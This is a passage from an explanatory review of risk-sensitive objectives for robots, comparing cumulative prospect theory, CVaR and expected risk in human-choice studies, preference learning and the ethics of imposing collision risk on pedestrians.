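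Malmir and colleagues give a better basis for comparing methods. They trained four policies with the time-to-collision estimate and four without it:

| Pedestrians | Collisions with people, with estimate | Collisions with people, without estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.7% | 8.6% |
| 7 | 9.0% | 13.2% |
| 10 | 18.4% | 24.2% |

At every crowd size, each of the four policies with the estimate had fewer such collisions than any of the four without it. There are 70 ways to divide eight policies into two groups of four, and only two of them separate the policies this completely, one in each direction. If the estimate made no difference, the chance of such a result would be 2/70, or about 3%.

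The repeated runs also revealed a fault that did not show up in the success rates. Six of the eight policies, three from each group, stood still when nobody else was in the room. Malmir and colleagues would not have found this by testing only the policy they had originally evaluated, because it did not have the fault.

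## Do people's own risk preferences fit these objectives?

A designer can have two reasons for giving a robot a CPT objective. The first is that the robot may perform more reliably, as the CPT agent did in the 2021 crowd experiment, and this benefit doesn't require people to follow CPT. The second is that a robot working among people and on their behalf should predict what they will do or choose what they would want. This reason depends on how people judge risk, and it could hold even if CPT training never improved a robot's average return.

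### Predicting what people will do

A robot can also use CPT to predict people's choices without adopting their risk preferences. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) gave robots a CPT model of the humans around them. In one study, 30 online participants imagined approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Stopping meant a fine for returning the car late, and running a red light meant a $500 ticket. Most chose to stop, even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red and driving on was better on average.

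In another study, people stacked cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21 points. Most of the 50 online participants chose the stable tower.

The usual model in robotics assumes that people make random errors but are most likely to pick the option with the highest expected reward, so it can't explain why most people would pick an option with a lower one. The CPT model can, and it fitted the choices better in both studies. In a lab test with ten people, the robot arm got in their way less when it used the CPT model, and they finished their towers sooner.

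These results show that people avoid risk, but they are weaker evidence for CPT. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, CPT predicts that people would choose the unstable tower, which scores 15.7 against 14.0 for the stable one. The CPT model did well because Kwon and colleagues fitted its parameters to the participants' choices. An expected-utility model with a slightly concave utility curve (an exponent below about 0.97) would also predict that people choose the stable tower.

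Risk attitudes mattered mainly when the options had similar average outcomes. When one option was much better on average, the drivers chose it in 93% of trials. Kwon and colleagues call the cautious choices suboptimal, and their robot takes them into account when planning but does not imitate them.

### Choosing a path through a crowded shop

*Robot Navigation in Risky, Crowded Environments* (Suresh, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) compared CPT, CVaR and expected risk as descriptions of how people choose a path. The 82 participants, recruited through a university, were aged 21 to 32 and mostly engineers. They imagined shopping for a delivery service during the COVID-19 pandemic. They had to get from the entrance to the milk, and a quick trip would bring better ratings and tips.

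| Path | Time | Sick people on the way |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 minutes | 0–1 |
| C | 10 minutes | 1–2 |
| B | 5 minutes | 2–3 |

Participants also saw how ill each person was and how likely that person was to cough at them. These details changed over nine trials, so the path with the best expected result changed too. In each trial, participants picked their favourite and least favourite path. On average, they leaned towards the fast, risky path.

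To compare the models, the researchers coded path A as 0, C as 0.5 and B as 1. They then measured how far each participant's favourites were from a model's choices, averaged over the nine trials. A score of 0 is a perfect match.

| Comparison | Average deviation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Choices by expected risk | 0.4 | 0.35–0.40 |
| Risk-averse choices | 0.3 | 0.31–0.36 |
| Risk-insensitive choices | 0.3 | 0.28–0.36 |
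| CVaR: the lower of the first two | 0.3 | 0.31–0.36 |
| CPT: the lowest of all three | 0.2 | 0.21–0.26 |

Suresh and colleagues conclude that CPT describes people better than CVaR or expected risk. But their scoring guarantees that CPT does at least as well as the other two. They reason that CPT can produce all three kinds of behaviour and CVaR only two, so after seeing a participant's choices, they give each model the best score among the kinds it can produce. The kind that only CPT covers fitted about as well as the risk-averse kind. If those two scores were unrelated across participants and roughly followed a bell curve, the better (lower) of the two would average about 0.24, which is close to CPT's published score.

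A fairer test would fit each model to some of a person's choices and use it to predict the rest. Nine trials are too few for this, and the researchers say a rigorous comparison needs more data per person. The finding that expected risk describes people poorly is better supported, because no participant followed it in all nine trials.

In this study, a weak response to risk was the behaviour that distinguished CPT from the other objectives, whereas designers often choose CPT because people overweight rare disasters. A designer therefore can't tell from a good fit to CPT whether to make the robot more or less careful.

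People also differed widely. When asked what had guided their choices, they gave risk 59% of the weight and time 41% on average, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. A standard questionnaire about risk-taking didn't predict their paths. A robot meant to match its user's preferences would probably have to learn them from that user's choices.

### Learning values from choices

In preference learning, a person compares pairs of robot behaviours, and a program infers a reward function from the answers. Most methods assume that people judge an uncertain outcome by its expected utility. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) tests what happens when that assumption is wrong.

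They built a two-dimensional simulation of corridors, doorways, crossings and open spaces with moving pedestrians. The robot could take one of seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left. For each action in each scene, they ran 50 simulations and recorded five features of each: the smallest gap between the robot and a pedestrian, how far the robot made people deviate from their paths, the robot's progress, the smoothness of its path and the number of collisions.

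No human took part. The users were programs that shared one fixed set of weights on the five features. One type judged actions by expected utility. Two others used CPT, one with Tversky and Kahneman's parameters and the other with stronger loss aversion and probability weighting. Each simulated user preferred action A to action B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\kappa\,(V(A) - V(B))\big)$$

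where $V$ is the user's value for an action, $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and $\kappa$ sets how consistent the user is. An expected-utility learner estimated only the feature weights from these answers. A CPT learner estimated the weights and the CPT parameters together.

The researchers tested the learners in new scenes by measuring regret, the value lost when the robot takes the learned model's choice instead of the user's. With CPT users, the CPT learner had substantially lower regret than the expected-utility learner, and its regret kept falling as it received more comparisons. The expected-utility learner did better with expected-utility users, because the CPT learner had to estimate unnecessary parameters. Tian and colleagues had similarly found that their CPT learner recovered rewards more accurately than a risk-neutral one in simulated two-player navigation.

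Both studies show that a learner does better with the right model of its user, but neither tests whether CPT is the right model of a real person.

### How a risk attitude passes for a value

Suppose a user regards a collision as exactly as bad as a delay of 1,000 seconds. The user has to choose between a certain delay and a 1% risk of a collision. Someone who weighted the risk by its true probability would accept a delay of up to 10 seconds. Tung and colleagues use the weighting function

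$$w(p) = e^{-(-\ln p)^{0.69}}$$

for losses, which turns 1% into 5.7%. The user therefore accepts a delay of up to 57 seconds. (Loss aversion has no effect here, because both options are losses compared with a quick, safe crossing. The utility curve is straight to keep the example simple.)

An expected-utility learner has no weighting function to adjust. If 57 seconds of delay is as bad as a 1% risk, it infers that a collision is as bad as 5,700 seconds. That reproduces the choices it learned from but gives the wrong answer at other probabilities:

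| Collision risk | Longest delay the user accepts | Expected-utility learner | User's values with true probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 22 s | 6 s | 1 s |
| 1% | 57 s | 57 s | 10 s |
| 10% | 169 s | 568 s | 100 s |
| 50% | 460 s | 2,840 s | 500 s |

The learner's robot takes more risk than the user would when collisions are rarer, and far less when they are likelier. Training on a mixture of probabilities wouldn't fix this, because no single collision penalty fits all four rows.

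The inferred value also depends on the user's reference point. If the user thinks of the slow crossing as normal, the time saved becomes a gain and the collision is the only loss. With the same parameters and a loss-aversion factor of 2.25, the user accepts a delay of up to 120 seconds to avoid the 1% risk. The learner would infer that a collision is as bad as a 12,000-second delay, although the user's view of collisions hasn't changed.

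A CPT learner can separate the 1,000-second loss from the probability weighting only if the comparisons cover several probabilities. If they all use a 1% probability, the learner can't distinguish a loss of 1,000 seconds weighted at 5.7% from a loss of 5,700 seconds weighted at 1%.

Once the learner has separated the user's values from their probability weighting, the designer has to decide whether the robot should combine those values with the true probabilities or with the user's weighted ones. The regret measure seems to be based on the weighted ones. If it scores actions by the user's CPT value, even a robot that knew the user's values perfectly would incur regret whenever it used the true probabilities.

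### Should a robot copy people's risk attitudes?

The case for copying a user's risk attitude begins with the range of attitudes people accept in each other. *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (Thoma, 2022) gives the example of a rescue centre that can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. The gamble saves more people on average, but many would choose the certain rescue even after careful thought, and this seems neither irrational nor immoral. Thoma argues that if a robot stands in for its user, it should match the user's considered judgement about risk as well as about outcomes. On this view, a robot that gives up only 10 seconds to avoid a 1% collision risk overrides the judgement of a user who would give up 57 seconds.

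Prashanth and colleagues suggested that overweighting rare disasters may also partly protect against errors in a model. This overweighting is well established in people. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, dozens and possibly hundreds of studies have replicated findings such as people paying more than $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $100.

CPT also includes habits that are harder to defend. In the last row of the table, the user accepts a 50% collision risk rather than a 461-second delay, although the average loss from the risk is 500 seconds. The shift from 57 to 120 seconds came only from a change in what the user regarded as normal.

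Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, propose axioms that would rule out both. They imagine an agency that requires a robot's owner to deposit enough money to cover the harm the robot might do, and ask what rules a sensible deposit would follow. Four of their six axioms are the conditions for coherence, including the one about adding a constant, which CPT fails. The other two require that combining risks that always rise and fall together doesn't lower the total deposit, and that two tasks with the same distribution of costs need the same deposit.

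The measures that satisfy all six are exactly the weighted averages of CVaR at different levels:

$$\rho(Z) = \int_0^1 \text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)\, d\nu(\alpha)$$

where $\nu$ spreads a total weight of 1 over the levels. The ordinary average and the worst case both belong to this family. None of its members favors a gamble over a certain result with the same average.

Even under the axioms, a suitable mixture of CVaR levels would accept the same delays as the user to avoid risks of 0.1%, 1% and 10%. But it would then have to accept a delay of at least 538 seconds to avoid the 50% risk, whereas the user would accept no more than 460. A designer can therefore copy the user's overweighting of rare disasters without copying their greater willingness to take the 50% risk. Majumdar and Pavone similarly suggest learning how people assess risk in a given setting, but considering only measures that satisfy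 the axioms.

Someone who favors copying people's risk preferences could reply that the axioms are less obvious than they look. Majumdar and Pavone assume that every cost can be priced in money. They justify the rule that doubling all costs doubles the deposit by comparing it to a change of units. But injuring twice as many people isn't a change of units, and could reasonably be considered more than twice as bad. Majumdar and Pavone also doubt that the two axioms about combining risks apply to low-level control, such as keeping a humanoid robot's torso upright while it looks at a target.

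However, this defence supports reflective caution more than CPT. In another of Thoma's examples, a self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one person, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two. Changing lanes causes fewer deaths on average, but Thoma expects many people to stay, to rule out killing two. CPT with the median parameters favours changing lanes (−0.035, compared with −0.040 for staying), partly because its utility curve counts two deaths as only 1.84 times as bad as one. The weighting formula is unreliable at such small probabilities, but a utility curve that flattens for large losses is a poor choice for a safety objective at any probability.

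Economists also disagree about whether the CPT pattern reflects people's preferences. In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) asked people to value lotteries, such as a 10% chance of $25, and riskless versions of them, such as 10% of $25 for certain. People showed the same apparent probability weighting and loss aversion in both, often equally strongly. Oprea concludes that much of the pattern comes from mistakes in valuing something complicated. If so, much of what an agent copied from this pattern would be mistakes rather than preferences.

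*Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity Comment* (Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues, 2025) attributes the result to a confusing design, because it was driven by the 75% of participants who got comprehension questions wrong. Oprea (2025) replies in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the pattern remains in the other 25% when measured by the mean instead of the median. The dispute matters for a robot that acts on people's behalf, but less for one that only predicts whether a driver will stop at a yellow light, because that robot has to predict the driver's mistakes too.

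### Whose risk counts?

This section has so far assumed that the user bears the consequences of the agent's actions. But a delivery robot that crosses a crowd to save its user time puts pedestrians at risk of a collision. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, uses the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's distinction between the people exposed to a risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide on it. Passengers in a self-driving car are exposed to its risks but also benefit from the ride, whereas a pedestrian may be exposed without benefiting or having agreed to the risk.

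This is a strong objection to copying the user's whole risk attitude. The return combines the user's delay and the pedestrian's injury in one number, so a CPT objective applies the same reference point to both. As in the two-route example, a high enough reference point can make the robot accept more crashes than a risk-neutral robot would. A late delivery may well feel like a loss to the user, but that doesn't justify putting a stranger at higher risk.

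*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) contrasts agents that copy their users' risk attitudes with agents whose attitudes developers set or tightly limit. It points out that some users may choose reckless agents, which gives developers legal and moral reasons to set limits. Thoma discusses the rule that anyone choosing for a person whose risk attitude is unknown should adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. If designers applied this rule to pedestrians, it would support giving rare collisions extra weight, whatever the user prefers.

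Thoma argues that, from the perspective of someone designing a whole fleet, each car should be risk-neutral. Suppose 100,000 cars face Thoma's lane choice independently. If they all stay in their lanes, about 300 people die. If they all change lanes, about 200 die, and the chance of more than 250 deaths is only about 0.7%, so the total is almost certain to be lower. A risk-neutral car can still be very careful if its designer sets a high enough penalty for a death.

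The fleet argument depends on collisions being independent. But robots in a fleet often run the same software, so one fault could cause many collisions on the same day and make the total much less predictable. It would then make more sense to apply caution to the fleet's total harm than to each crossing separately.

Goodall questions risk neutrality for another reason. Societies spend far more to rescue trapped miners than to prevent the same number of statistical deaths, so the weight given to a death should perhaps rise steeply as the death becomes more certain. Such a weighting would be nearly the reverse of the one in CPT.

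People also care who bears the risk. Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, asked almost 11,000 people in eight countries how self-driving cars should distribute risk among road users. Preferences were very similar across countries, and the vast majority of respondents did not choose simply to minimise the probability of an accident. An objective that depends only on total return can't represent such preferences unless the reward already distinguishes between the people at risk.

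A designer could separate the two interests by first limiting the risk to pedestrians, then using the user's attitude only to set how the robot trades time against other inconveniences within that limit. A limit on the total risk could still leave it unfairly distributed. Goodall describes a patent in which a car between a truck and a small car moves towards the small car, presumably because hitting it would do less damage. Over millions of miles, this would shift crashes from truck drivers to the drivers of small cars, who never agreed to it.
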